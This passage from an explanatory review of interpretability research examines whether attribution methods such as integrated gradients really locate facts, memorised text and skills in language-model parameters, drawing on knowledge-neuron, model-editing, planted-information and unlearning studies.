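The damage fell mainly on the chosen relation. But a perplexity above 1,000 suggests that BERT could hardly predict people's birthplaces or occupations even before the damage. The damage was smallest for citizenship, which BERT had predicted best.

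In a third experiment, they tried to change facts by editing the vectors of about four neurons. They subtracted the embedding of the old answer and added eight times the embedding of the new one. The new answer became BERT's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited the same number of random neurons. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because a neuron's vector is added to the residual stream in proportion to the neuron's activation, and most random neurons are probably close to inactive on a given prompt. Editing them would fail to change the answer no matter where the fact is stored. A fairer control would have been neurons that are equally active on the prompt but have low attribution scores.

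None of these experiments tested sufficiency, because the rest of the network kept running in all of them.

### Neurons for grammar

If the procedure finds neurons that store facts, it should give a different kind of result for something that isn't a fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied it to grammar in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses", and scored each of BERT's neurons by how much it contributed to the probability of the correct word.

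The search traced the choice of determiner to two neurons. One appeared in the results for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and the other for at least three-quarters of the nouns paired with "this" or "that". Grammar was about as localised as facts. To get two to five neurons, Niu and colleagues had to set the share of prompts in step 4 between 62% and 78% for six tests of determiner agreement, and between 52% and 81% for six selected factual relations. Both kinds of neuron were in the top layers.

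Suppressing the plural neuron made BERT less likely to use "these" and "those", and also "two", "both" and "several", which were not used in the search. The neuron therefore has a fairly general effect on number. But suppressing it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which more often goes with a plural noun but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

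Suppressing the neurons rarely changed which determiner BERT chose. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8% on the main test and by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points on three related tests. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues on two larger models, in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the desired answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time. The neurons are not necessary in either domain, because the rest of the network usually produces the same answer without them.

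Integrated gradients picked a third neuron most consistently for singular determiners, but it was a false positive. It passed the filter for 92% of the nouns with "this" and 90% of those with "that", more often than the neuron that Niu and colleagues chose as the singular one. They excluded the third neuron because it also appeared for a few nouns with "these", and suppressing it had no clear effect on number.

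Niu and colleagues argue that MLP neurons hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Part of their evidence comes from ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), Meng and colleagues' method for editing a fact with a small, calculated change to one MLP weight matrix. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain.

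These failures show that the edits didn't change everything a person would count as the same fact, but the edited weights may still store something. A model could store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" separately, so that editing one leaves the other intact. Whether either counts as knowledge is partly a question of definition. The edits also seldom changed BERT's prediction, which is more informative about localisation.

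### Reworded questions, different neurons

The fourth step of the search assumes that paraphrases of a fact rely on the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this assumption on GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They found the neurons for each wording separately, and then calculated

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{neurons found for more than one wording}}{\text{neurons found for any wording}}$$

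For example, if three wordings give the sets {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {6, 7, 8}, only neuron 3 appears more than once, so the consistency is one in eight. This measure is lenient because a neuron doesn't have to appear for every wording.

Chen and colleagues classed a fact as inconsistent if it scored below a fixed cut-off. With Dai and colleagues' method, 44% of facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 60% in Llama 2 and 84% in Llama 3. These percentages depend on the cut-off, but scores were low in all three models. Inconsistent facts averaged 0.03 or 0.04, and even consistent ones only 0.16 to 0.21. These scores reflect far more overlap than chance would produce among hundreds of thousands of neurons, but most of the neurons found for a fact were specific to one wording.

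They then erased facts by setting the weights of the chosen neurons to zero. The first three columns of scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Neurons erased for inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B | Success on the original wording | Success on paraphrases | Unrelated answers preserved | Rise in perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those found for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
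| Those found for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Those with high and steady scores across wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Erasing the neurons found for one wording of a fact left unrelated answers intact but hardly affected paraphrases. Erasing the neurons found for all the wordings did affect the paraphrases, but it damaged unrelated answers so much that it fails the specificity test. Some of this damage may come from removing more neurons, and the comparison doesn't include a random set of the same size to check this. Even on the original wording, the erasure scored only about a third of the maximum, so the neurons are not strictly necessary for most queries either.

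Chen and colleagues propose that neurons correspond to a query, meaning a particular way of asking for a fact, rather than to the fact itself. In their account, attention selects the neurons used for each query. When they suppressed the strongest attention scores on a prompt, the neurons found for that prompt became less active, while those found for its paraphrases hardly changed. If they are right, where a model stores Ireland's capital depends on how the query is worded.

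An unreliable score could also produce different neurons for each wording. Three attribution methods all classed 77% of facts in Llama 3 as inconsistent, but all three are versions of integrated gradients, so they may share the same faults. The last row of the table suggests that the scores were part of the problem. For this row, Chen and colleagues ranked neurons by their average score across wordings, with a penalty for variation. This raised success on paraphrases from 0.04 to 0.30 with little damage elsewhere. So even for inconsistent facts, different wordings seem to share some useful neurons that the single-wording search missed.

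*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) reports the opposite problem, in which the same neurons score highly for unrelated facts. Balogh applied Dai and colleagues' scoring to the final MLP layer of GPT-2 Small with 20 prompts. Eight neurons were among the 20 highest-scoring on at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". A filter based on paraphrases would not remove such neurons, because they score highly however someone words the question. Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. Dai and colleagues' rule selects neurons with large positive scores, so removing them should have lowered that probability.

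Balogh argues that these neurons push the output towards common words such as "the" and "in", and that integrated gradients selects them for this influence rather than for storing facts. The evidence comes from a few prompts and one layer of a small model, and Balogh leaves open whether the same is true of BERT. Dai and colleagues found little overlap between the neurons for different relations in BERT, which suggests that it may not be.

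### Editing works where tracing finds little

Dai and colleagues supported their claim partly by editing the neurons they had found. It seems sound to infer that if changing a part changes the fact, the part probably holds the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work best where a fact appears to be stored.

They located facts with causal tracing, the form of activation patching described earlier with the Space Needle. In the noised run, they restored the original outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at one token and measured how much of the answer's probability returned:

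$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

In the paper's example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 originally and 0.001 with noise, so a restoration that brought it back to 0.462 would have an effect of 0.5. Causal tracing intervenes on the model directly and doesn't use gradients, so errors in gradient scores can't explain the results, which concern localisation in general.

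Hase and colleagues tested GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For 652 facts that the model recalled correctly, they used ROME to insert a false answer, such as placing the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They repeated this at nine layers and measured success as the increase in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible increase.

If edits worked best where facts are stored, success at a layer would rise with the tracing effect there. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in success that each factor could explain:

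| Share of variation explained ($R^2$) | Edited prompt | Paraphrases of it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of layer alone | 0.947 | 0.279 |
| Tracing effect alone | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| Both | 0.948 | 0.303 |

The first column may have had little room for a correlation, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last and so hardly varied within a layer. This is less of a concern for the paraphrase column, where the choice of layer left most of the variation unexplained and the tracing effect still explained only 2.4 percentage points more.

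Causal tracing was no more useful for other kinds of edit. The tracing effect added at most 0.3 percentage points for erasing a fact, which is the edit that should benefit most from knowing where the fact is stored. The largest gain was 3.2 points, in a task designed to resemble tracing, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer even when noise was added to the subject. Results were similar for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

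Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model gathers at other layers. Causal tracing estimates which internal vectors carry a fact during a run, while editing depends on where a change to the weights can alter the output. Both measurements can be accurate and still give different results. If so, a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited part originally held the fact.

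Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reach the same conclusion by a different method. They developed a way to find the best possible edit at a chosen location in a model, and they report one case where edits at random locations worked as well as training the whole model to behave as intended. An optimised edit adds new information, so it may succeed at a location that contained nothing relevant before.

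This objection weakens Dai and colleagues' experiment on changing facts more than their suppression test. Setting a neuron to zero only removes its contribution, so the 29% drop is still evidence that the neurons contribute to the answer.

### More than one route to the same fact

A fact may also have no unique location. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a name before the model can answer a question about it. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

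They first found the earliest layer after which the vectors for "Angela Merkel" needed no further processing, by copying those vectors unchanged into all later layers and checking whether the model still answered "German". Then they tried to skip earlier layers. They passed Merkel's vectors directly from one layer to another and filled the layers in between with vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name. The search skipped as many layers as possible at each step.

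For most facts, the remaining set contained several layers with gaps between them. When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into later layers, it usually found at least one other set that produced the right answer, which was often longer and deeper in the network.

Each set of layers is enough to process the name, but this is a limited test of sufficiency because every layer still processes the rest of the prompt. Each layer in a set is necessary when the layers outside the set are bypassed. But if another set can do the same processing, the full model may not need any one of these layers, as with the two interchangeable parts of $\min(1, a+b)$.

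Hochman and colleagues suggest that this may explain Hase and colleagues' results. If a name has to go through several transformations, an edit could succeed by changing one of them, even if the fact comes from another layer. They did not test this by editing the layers they found.

Some information seems to depend on a single neuron. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports neurons in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B that respond to one person or thing across aliases, misspellings and languages. Multiplying such a neuron's activation by a negative number made the model much worse at recalling facts about that entity, but it still wrote fluently and answered questions about other entities almost as well as before. For many entities, activating the neuron at a placeholder word let the model recall the facts.

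This is good evidence of specificity, but a negative activation pushes the model in the opposite direction instead of just removing the neuron's contribution, so the result doesn't show that the model would fail without the neuron. The neurons also seem to identify whom a question is about, and the facts themselves could be stored elsewhere. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other six models tested. The search looked for neurons that respond steadily to an entity across many prompts and did not use integrated gradients, so its success doesn't show that Dai and colleagues' method works.

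### How far this applies to skills

Dai and colleagues' procedure depends on every paraphrase of a fact having the same answer, which isn't true of the examples of a skill. A neuron that raises the probability of "Dublin" can score highly on every paraphrase about Ireland's capital. If researchers applied step 4 to thousands of sums with different answers, it would discard a neuron that helps only with sums whose answers end in 2, even if the model relies on it, but keep one that merely predicts that a number comes next. The filter could therefore remove parts of the skill and keep parts that many other tasks share.

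Niu and colleagues' grammar tests come closer to testing a skill, because number agreement applies to any noun. The two neurons they found for determiners also affected words outside the search, as neurons behind a general ability should. But the model had only four determiners to choose from. When it had to choose the noun instead, as in "that grocery store" or "that grocery stores", the search returned dozens of neurons in BERT. The number of neurons found depended on which word the model had to predict, although the grammatical rule was the same.

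Skills may not be harder to locate than facts. Hase and colleagues warn that other forms of knowledge may behave differently from facts. A model also uses a common skill far more often than most individual facts, which could lead training to give that skill dedicated parts. The findings about editing apply more directly to skills, because an optimised change can add a behaviour whether or not the edited part was responsible for it before. To tell whether a method has found the right neurons, researchers would need a model in which they already know where the information is.

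## When information is planted in known parameters, do the methods find it, and does finding it help?

Nobody knows in advance which neurons of an ordinary language model hold a given fact, so researchers can't directly check whether an attribution method has picked the right ones. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) argue in *LACUNA* that checking it against another attribution method is circular. Suppose integrated gradients picks 1,000 neurons and another method picks 900 of the same ones. Both could be choosing the wrong neurons for the same reason, such as a bias towards neurons with large activations.

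Interventions give a more independent check, but ablation misses components that have backups, and Hase and colleagues found that edits can succeed at layers where tracing finds little of the fact.

In a planted-location experiment, researchers choose some parameters, train new information into those alone, and test whether a method can find them. If the rest of the model stays frozen, resetting the chosen parameters to their old values would remove the information completely, so the set is necessary, though some parameters in it may do nothing. The set isn't sufficient, because the rest of the network still has to process the prompt and turn the result into words.

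### How much of a planted sentence do the methods find?

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the COVID-19 virus. They used four models with older training data, from the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a Pythia model with 6.9 billion. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model and picked 0.1% or 1% of its MLP neurons at random. They trained only those neurons' output vectors, the $v_j$ that each neuron adds to the residual stream, until the copy had memorised the sentence.

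The study compared five ways of scoring the neurons. Integrated gradients scaled the activations up from zero, as in the search for knowledge neurons. "Zero-out" removed one neuron at a time and recorded how much the loss on the sentence rose. "Activations" multiplied the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its output vector, without using derivatives of the output.

The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, came from research on pruning and are forms of mask learning. Slimming multiplies each neuron's activation by an adjustable number $m_j$ and trains those numbers while the model's weights stay fixed:

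$$\min_m \;\; \text{loss on the sentence} \;+\; \lambda \sum_j |m_j|$$

The second term pushes every $m_j$ towards zero, so a neuron keeps a high value only if the model needs it to recite the sentence. Slimming leaves many neurons with intermediate values, but the final test either keeps or removes each neuron. Hard Concrete corrects this mismatch by pushing each value close to 0 or 1.

Chang and colleagues planted information in 0.1% of the neurons, then used each method to select the same number of neurons. The table shows the percentage of the planted neurons that each method found. Because the two numbers are equal, this is also the percentage of selected neurons that were correct.

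| Planted neurons found (%) | GPT-2, 124M | GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | Pythia, 2.8B | Pythia, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| Slimming | 58.9 | 35.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| Zero-out | 54.1 | 14.3 | 16.5 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 29.3 |
| Activations | 11.1 | 7.5 | 21.6 | 34.0 |
| Random choice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Integrated gradients did far better than chance but worse than Hard Concrete. The information was planted in 0.1% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 MLP neurons, or about 307. Selecting 307 neurons at random would find fewer than one of these on average. With the same number of selections, integrated gradients found about 42 and Hard Concrete found about 146. With five times as many selections, integrated gradients found 29.7% of the neurons holding the information and Hard Concrete found 68.0%.

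When Chang and colleagues trained a sentence into 1% of a model's neurons, integrated gradients found only 4.3% of those neurons in GPT-2 XL and 12.8% in the largest Pythia model, compared with 1% by chance. They suggest that a sentence is easier to find when fewer neurons store it. They also acknowledge that a model may not use every neuron they trained, so some of the missed neurons may contribute nothing. This can't explain the differences between methods, because all of them searched for the same neurons.

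Zero-out measures each neuron's effect directly, by removing the neuron and running the model again, yet it found about as many planted neurons as integrated gradients did. Better estimates of what each neuron does alone would therefore probably not have closed the gap. The problem seems to be that hundreds of neurons jointly store the sentence, so the effect of removing one is a poor indication of whether it belongs to that group. Chang and colleagues attribute the pruning methods' success to adjusting many neurons at once.

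Attribution scores also measure something different from what this test counts as correct. To recite a definition, the model also uses neurons from its original training that handle grammar and common phrases. These neurons raise the probability of the right words, so their high scores are justified, but the test counts them as errors because they hold none of the planted information. In both Pythia models, integrated gradients found fewer planted neurons than the simple Activations score.

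### Deleting text that the models already knew

Forcing a sentence into random neurons might produce an unusual kind of memory, so Chang and colleagues also tested text that the models had memorised in ordinary training. They collected 505 sequences for each Pythia model and 105 for GPT-2 XL, including famous quotations, a software licence and the digits of pi. Because the true location of this text is unknown, they removed the neurons that a method selected for one sequence and measured how well the model could still predict that sequence and the others. They preferred removal to editing because an optimised edit can succeed even in the wrong place.

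The next table gives the average fall in accuracy for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia after 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest were removed. Accuracy is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the true preceding text, and it started near 100%.

| Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Chosen sequence | Other memorised sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 | 14.7 |
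| Slimming | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random choice | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Integrated gradients did only moderately well on the necessity test, since the model still predicted about two-thirds of the chosen sequence without the selected neurons. It looks like the best method in the table on the specificity test, but it also erased less than the pruning methods did. At similar amounts of erasure, neither integrated gradients nor Hard Concrete is consistently more specific. When Chang and colleagues removed only 0.1% of the neurons, Hard Concrete lowered accuracy by 29.2 points on the chosen sequence and 3.8 points on the others. It erased nearly as much as integrated gradients with a fifth as many neurons, and did slightly less damage to the other sequences. In the smaller Pythia, the same comparison favours integrated gradients, which lowered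 accuracy on the other sequences by 2.1 points, compared with 3.7 for Hard Concrete.

The damage to other sequences followed a pattern. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons that Hard Concrete found for one mailing address also made the model forget other addresses. Similarly, removing the neurons for a passage from a poem, Shakespeare or the Bible made it forget passages from the others, perhaps because web pages of famous quotations often print them together. Chang and colleagues suggest that Hard Concrete may fail to isolate the neurons for one address, or that the model may store several addresses in the same neurons, in which case no method could find a set that belongs to just one. The planting test can't show which explanation is right, because each copy of the model learned only one new sentence.

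They also used integrated gradients scores to choose which neurons to remove from GPT-2 XL, and compared removing neurons across 47 layers with removing the same number from a single layer. Spreading the removals erased much more of the chosen sequence, except when the single layer was one near the bottom of the network, where the removals badly damaged every memorised sequence. A memorised sequence therefore seems to be spread over many layers, even if only a small share of neurons in each layer matters to it.

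### Unlearning in the right place and in the wrong place

Finding the right parameters should help with unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces specified information. Some researchers locate the information first, hoping that changing only those parameters will leave everything else intact. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They trained both models on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then tried to make the models forget 10% of the answers and keep the rest.

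Lee and colleagues compared three methods for choosing which 10% of the MLP output vectors to change. The first was the Activations score from Chang and colleagues. The second, MemFlex, selects vectors with a large gradient on the answers to forget, if it points in a different direction from the gradient on the answers to keep. The third, WAGLE, averages the weight-times-gradient scores within a vector and adjusts them for the risk of harming what the model should retain. They then applied the same unlearning procedure to each selection and to random selections of the same size, training the model to make the unwanted answers less probable than they were originally.

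Lee and colleagues base their main measure on extraction strength, which is high if the model can finish an answer after seeing only a little of it. If the model completes a ten-token answer after seeing three tokens, the strength is 0.7. Unlearning should lower this number for the forgotten answers and keep it high for the others. They blended the original and unlearned models in different proportions, plotted retention against forgetting, and calculated the area under the curve. An area of 1 would mean complete forgetting with no loss of retention, while an area of 0.5 would result if every gain in forgetting brought an equal loss of retention.

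| Area under the curve | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

Random vectors had the highest area in both models. They also did best on a second measure, which compares how well the models have forgotten once their general usefulness has fallen to 95% of its original level. On Llama, however, the area for random vectors was only 0.004 above WAGLE's, less than the standard deviation of 0.005 across random selections. In two variants of the experiment, WAGLE had a slightly larger area than random vectors (0.526 to 0.521 and 0.498 to 0.493), but it still did worse on the second measure. The results show no benefit from localisation, but they don't establish that choosing at random is generally better. Lee and colleagues did not test integrated gradients.

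These failures could mean that the three methods picked the wrong vectors, or that the right vectors offer no advantage. To separate the two, Lee and colleagues planted the information themselves:

1. They trained each model on the answers to keep, updating all its parameters.
2. They chose 10% of the MLP output vectors at random and trained the answers to forget into those vectors alone.
3. They unlearned those answers by changing either the true 10% or a different random 10%.

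They repeated this with five random choices of vectors and four unlearning procedures on both models, using two measures, which gave 16 comparisons between the true and the random region. The true region had the better average in nine and the random region in seven. The average areas never differed by more than 0.007, and every p-value was above 0.3, so differences of this size would often arise by chance. High p-values don't prove that the regions are equally good, but random vectors had beaten the localisation methods by 0.04 or more on OLMo, and a benefit of that size from the true region would have been hard to miss. A smaller test with invented personal records gave the same result.

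Lee and colleagues then tested whether the unlearning procedures were too indirect to benefit from the true location, since most of them train the model only on its final output. They trained the later model's MLP layers to reproduce the layer outputs of the model from step 1, which had never seen the unwanted answers. Changing the random region matched those outputs about as closely as changing the true one. They conclude that no fixed set of parameters has to change for unlearning to work, which agrees with Wang and Veitch's result for edits at random locations.

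While Lee and colleagues changed the random 10%, however, the planted vectors kept the values they had when the model could produce the unwanted answers. The changed vectors could therefore only counteract the planted ones, and resetting the changed vectors would bring every answer back. Lee and colleagues measured how well the models suppressed the answers but did not test whether the answers would return after further training.

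### Personal details scattered over single weights

Boglioni and colleagues built LACUNA to test whether unlearning methods change the weights that hold the information or only suppress its output. They planted details of 1,200 invented people in OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The details included email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own 5% of the eligible weights, chosen individually from the attention and MLP matrices.

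During further training, text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights. Three of the groups supplied the details to forget, and the other three supplied the details to keep. The true location of the details to forget, or "forget mask", therefore covers 15% of the eligible weights. Smaller masks were impractical because neither model memorised the details well enough when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights.

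To measure precision, Boglioni and colleagues scored each weight by how unlearning had changed it, such as by the size of the change or how far it reversed the change made by planting. Precision is the probability that a random weight inside the forget mask scores higher than a random one outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tried several scores and reported the most favourable for each unlearning method.

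AlphaEdit changes MLP output matrices in a few of the earlier layers, while MemFlex uses gradients to decide which modules to change. SimNPO trains the whole model to make the unwanted answers less likely, without locating anything first. Boglioni and colleagues also built an oracle called OracleGrad, which receives the forget mask and changes only the weights inside it. It raises the loss on the answers to forget while lowering the loss on those to keep. The table gives the results for email addresses on the smaller model.

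| | Precision | Correct tokens in answers to forget (%) | Correct tokens in answers to keep (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 |

SimNPO suppressed most of the unwanted answers, although it was barely better than chance at placing its changes in the right parameters. Its precision stayed between 0.512 and 0.516 for every kind of detail in both models, while the oracle's stayed between 0.910 and 0.915. The oracle also erased email addresses more durably. After Boglioni and colleagues trained the unlearned models on other people's details, the oracle's model leaked the fewest of the forgotten addresses.

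Precision here measures where an unlearning method's updates fall, so it doesn't directly test a saliency map, and Boglioni and colleagues did not score the weights with integrated gradients. But any gradient score would probably recover this mask poorly. As shown earlier, the gradient of a weight in a linear layer is the layer's input multiplied by the gradient at its output, summed over tokens, and the weight's own value does not appear in the sum. If a neuron's two inputs both equal 1 and its output gradient is 2, both weights have a gradient of 2, even if only one holds planted information.

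Multiplying the gradient by the weight would help only if planted weights had unusual values. Boglioni and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise planted weights, but its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) was 0.485, little better than the 0.438 from guessing. Chang and colleagues' planted neurons were easier to detect because a neuron's gradient depends on its whole output vector, which the planting had changed.

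The mask's weights are also scattered at random through every eligible matrix, so AlphaEdit and MemFlex can't gain much by choosing some matrices over others. Boglioni and colleagues checked the precision of both methods within the components they can edit and found no improvement. They had also tried masks made of whole neurons and attention heads, which held the details about equally well, but chose scattered weights because these require no assumptions about the architecture. Masks of whole neurons would have been a better test of methods that score neurons.

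### Why do the two experiments disagree about location?

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from unlearning in the parameters where the information was planted, while Boglioni and colleagues present their oracle as evidence that precise unlearning works better and lasts longer. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
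|---|---|---|
| Planted unit | Whole output vectors of MLP neurons | Single weights in attention and MLP matrices |
| Size of the true location | 10% of the vectors | 15% of the eligible weights |
| Planting | Fine-tuning with everything else frozen | Longer training mixed with ordinary text, which could change all weights |
| Information to keep | Learned by all parameters | Personal details in separate masks |
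| Outcome | Forgetting and retention in the model's answers | The same, plus general ability and leakage after further training |
| Comparison for the true location | A random region of equal size with the same unlearning procedure | Other unlearning methods with different procedures |

The last row is the most important. Lee and colleagues changed only the location, so any difference in their results would have been due to it. Boglioni and colleagues changed the location and the procedure together. Their oracle might have done well because its training struck a well-tuned balance between the answers to forget and those to keep, or because it changed only 15% of the eligible weights. To measure the background changes that unlearning causes, they used a control model with no details planted in the masked weights, which their appendices describe. But they report no run of the oracle's procedure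 restricted to a random mask of the same size.

This control matters for interpreting the effects on general ability. On the larger model, SimNPO cut scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, by 25 to 31 percentage points, while the oracle changed them by at most 1.5. Working in the right place may not explain all of this gap, because SimNPO could change every weight, and restricting it to any 15% of them might have prevented much of the damage.

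The results on durability are mixed as well. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted leakage as well as the oracle did, although its precision was about 0.51, compared with 0.91 for the oracle. This suggests that changing the right weights isn't the only way to make unlearning durable. Boglioni and colleagues note that their leakage test was simple, so a stronger attack might still reveal a difference. SimNPO also removed phone numbers more completely than the oracle did. On the smaller model, 1.7% of phone number tokens were still correct after SimNPO, compared with 6.3% after the oracle.

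The results may also disagree partly because the experiments stored the information to keep in different places. Lee and colleagues trained every parameter on the answers to keep, so changing the true region put those answers at about as much risk as changing a random one. Boglioni and colleagues stored the other people's details in separate weights, which the oracle could not change. Knowing the true location is more likely to help in their design, although a random mask that avoided those weights would have protected the details equally well.

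Boglioni and colleagues also put different types of information in the forget and keep sets, for example email addresses to forget and another type of detail to keep. In early tests, some methods had done poorly when both sets contained the same type. Deleting one person's address while keeping everyone else's would be harder, perhaps because of the kind of confusion between addresses seen in GPT-2 XL.

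Both findings can be true, because hiding an answer is different from removing its source. The experiment by Lee and colleagues is better evidence about hiding, and it indicates that hiding an answer doesn't require targeting the true location. Removing the planted change does require changing the planted weights, but this is true by construction and would hold even if it made no practical difference. It is still unknown whether unlearning in the right place makes an answer harder to recover. To find out, someone would have to run the same unlearning procedure in the true location and in a random one, then try to recover the answers from both models.

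### Would a model store the information this way by itself?

Planting information fixes where a model stores it. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) give a reason to think that information would be harder to isolate if its location were not fixed. They trained small language models on simple stories and repeated 100 of the stories 128 times so that the models would memorise them. In a second version, they attached a string of random tokens to each repeated story. The models could store both kinds of text in any of their parameters.

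Ghosal and colleagues then used integrated gradients to choose neurons to remove. This erased the random strings with little damage to the model, but it was much less effective on the natural stories. A pruning method also did more damage when it removed natural stories than when it removed random strings. They explain that a model can memorise ordinary prose by reusing the features it already has for language, whereas random tokens have little in common with anything else it needs to predict. They support this with a proof that training a simplified linear network does not lead to the solution that keeps memorised content separate from general features.

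This suggests that planted information is often easier to isolate than information memorised in ordinary training, since planting forces it into separate parameters and ordinary training might not. The type of information also matters, because a driver's licence number is closer to a random string than a definition or a fact about an author, which resemble ordinary prose. A method that finds planted licence numbers may still fail on a paragraph that the model memorised in its original training.

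Scattered masks could make planted information harder to find in another way. In ordinary training, the weights with the largest gradients tend to change the most, so a gradient computed later on the same text may still point to some of the weights that store it. A random mask selects weights regardless of their gradients, which removes this connection. A precision near 0.5 on LACUNA therefore doesn't show that gradients would do equally badly on information learned in ordinary training.

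Chang et al. and Lee et al. also planted information only in MLP neurons, assuming that a model mainly stores its knowledge there. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) casts some doubt on this assumption. It reports an influential "memorization head", an attention head involved in recalling 100-token paragraphs the model memorised in ordinary training. A test confined to MLP neurons can't show whether a method would find such a head.

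Knowing where information is stored may not make it possible to remove it cleanly. Ghosal and colleagues directed all updates from repeated text into designated neurons, so they knew by design where the memorised stories were stored. But the rest of the network came to rely on those neurons, and removing them made the model worse at predicting new text.

All these experiments used memorised text or facts, which have fixed answers that researchers can train into chosen parameters. A skill such as addition has no single answer, and it may share parts with counting, reading numbers and other abilities. Planting information can show whether a method finds a small set of parameters when one exists, but researchers have to study models trained without planting to learn whether skills occupy such sets.

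## Are skills held in small sets of parameters at all?

If no small set of parameters carries out addition, even a perfect attribution method can't find one. Several studies claim that such sets exist for skills ranging from school maths to judging the tone of a review. These studies count different units, including single weights, neurons, attention heads and the connections between components. They also differ in which parts of the model they leave running outside the set, which affects how small the set can be.

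### A few thousand weights can carry what fine-tuning adds

In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) studied skills that a model acquires through fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT with roughly 100 million parameters, on 13 tasks, such as judging the sentiment of reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

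Every weight then has two values, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ from before fine-tuning and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ from after it. Panigrahi and colleagues "graft" a few of the new values onto the old model:

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \gamma \odot (\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

The mask $\gamma$ has a 1 for each chosen weight and a 0 for every other weight, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.20 to 0.26, the graft uses 0.26 if that weight's mask entry is 1 and 0.20 if it is 0.

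A good mask has few ones and gives a low loss on the task. There are far too many masks to try them all, so Panigrahi and colleagues let the entries take values between 0 and 1 and adjusted them by gradient descent. They started with the one weight in 100,000 that had moved the most, and gave each weight an adjustable number $S_i$ that could reverse its starting entry:

$$\gamma_i = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma(S_i) & \text{if weight } i \text{ is in the starting mask} \\ \sigma(S_i) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

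The sigmoid function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At first $\sigma(S_i)$ is close to 0 everywhere, so the mask matches the starting mask. The search runs for only 100 steps, so most entries stay near their starting values and the mask stays small.

The gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to a mask entry is

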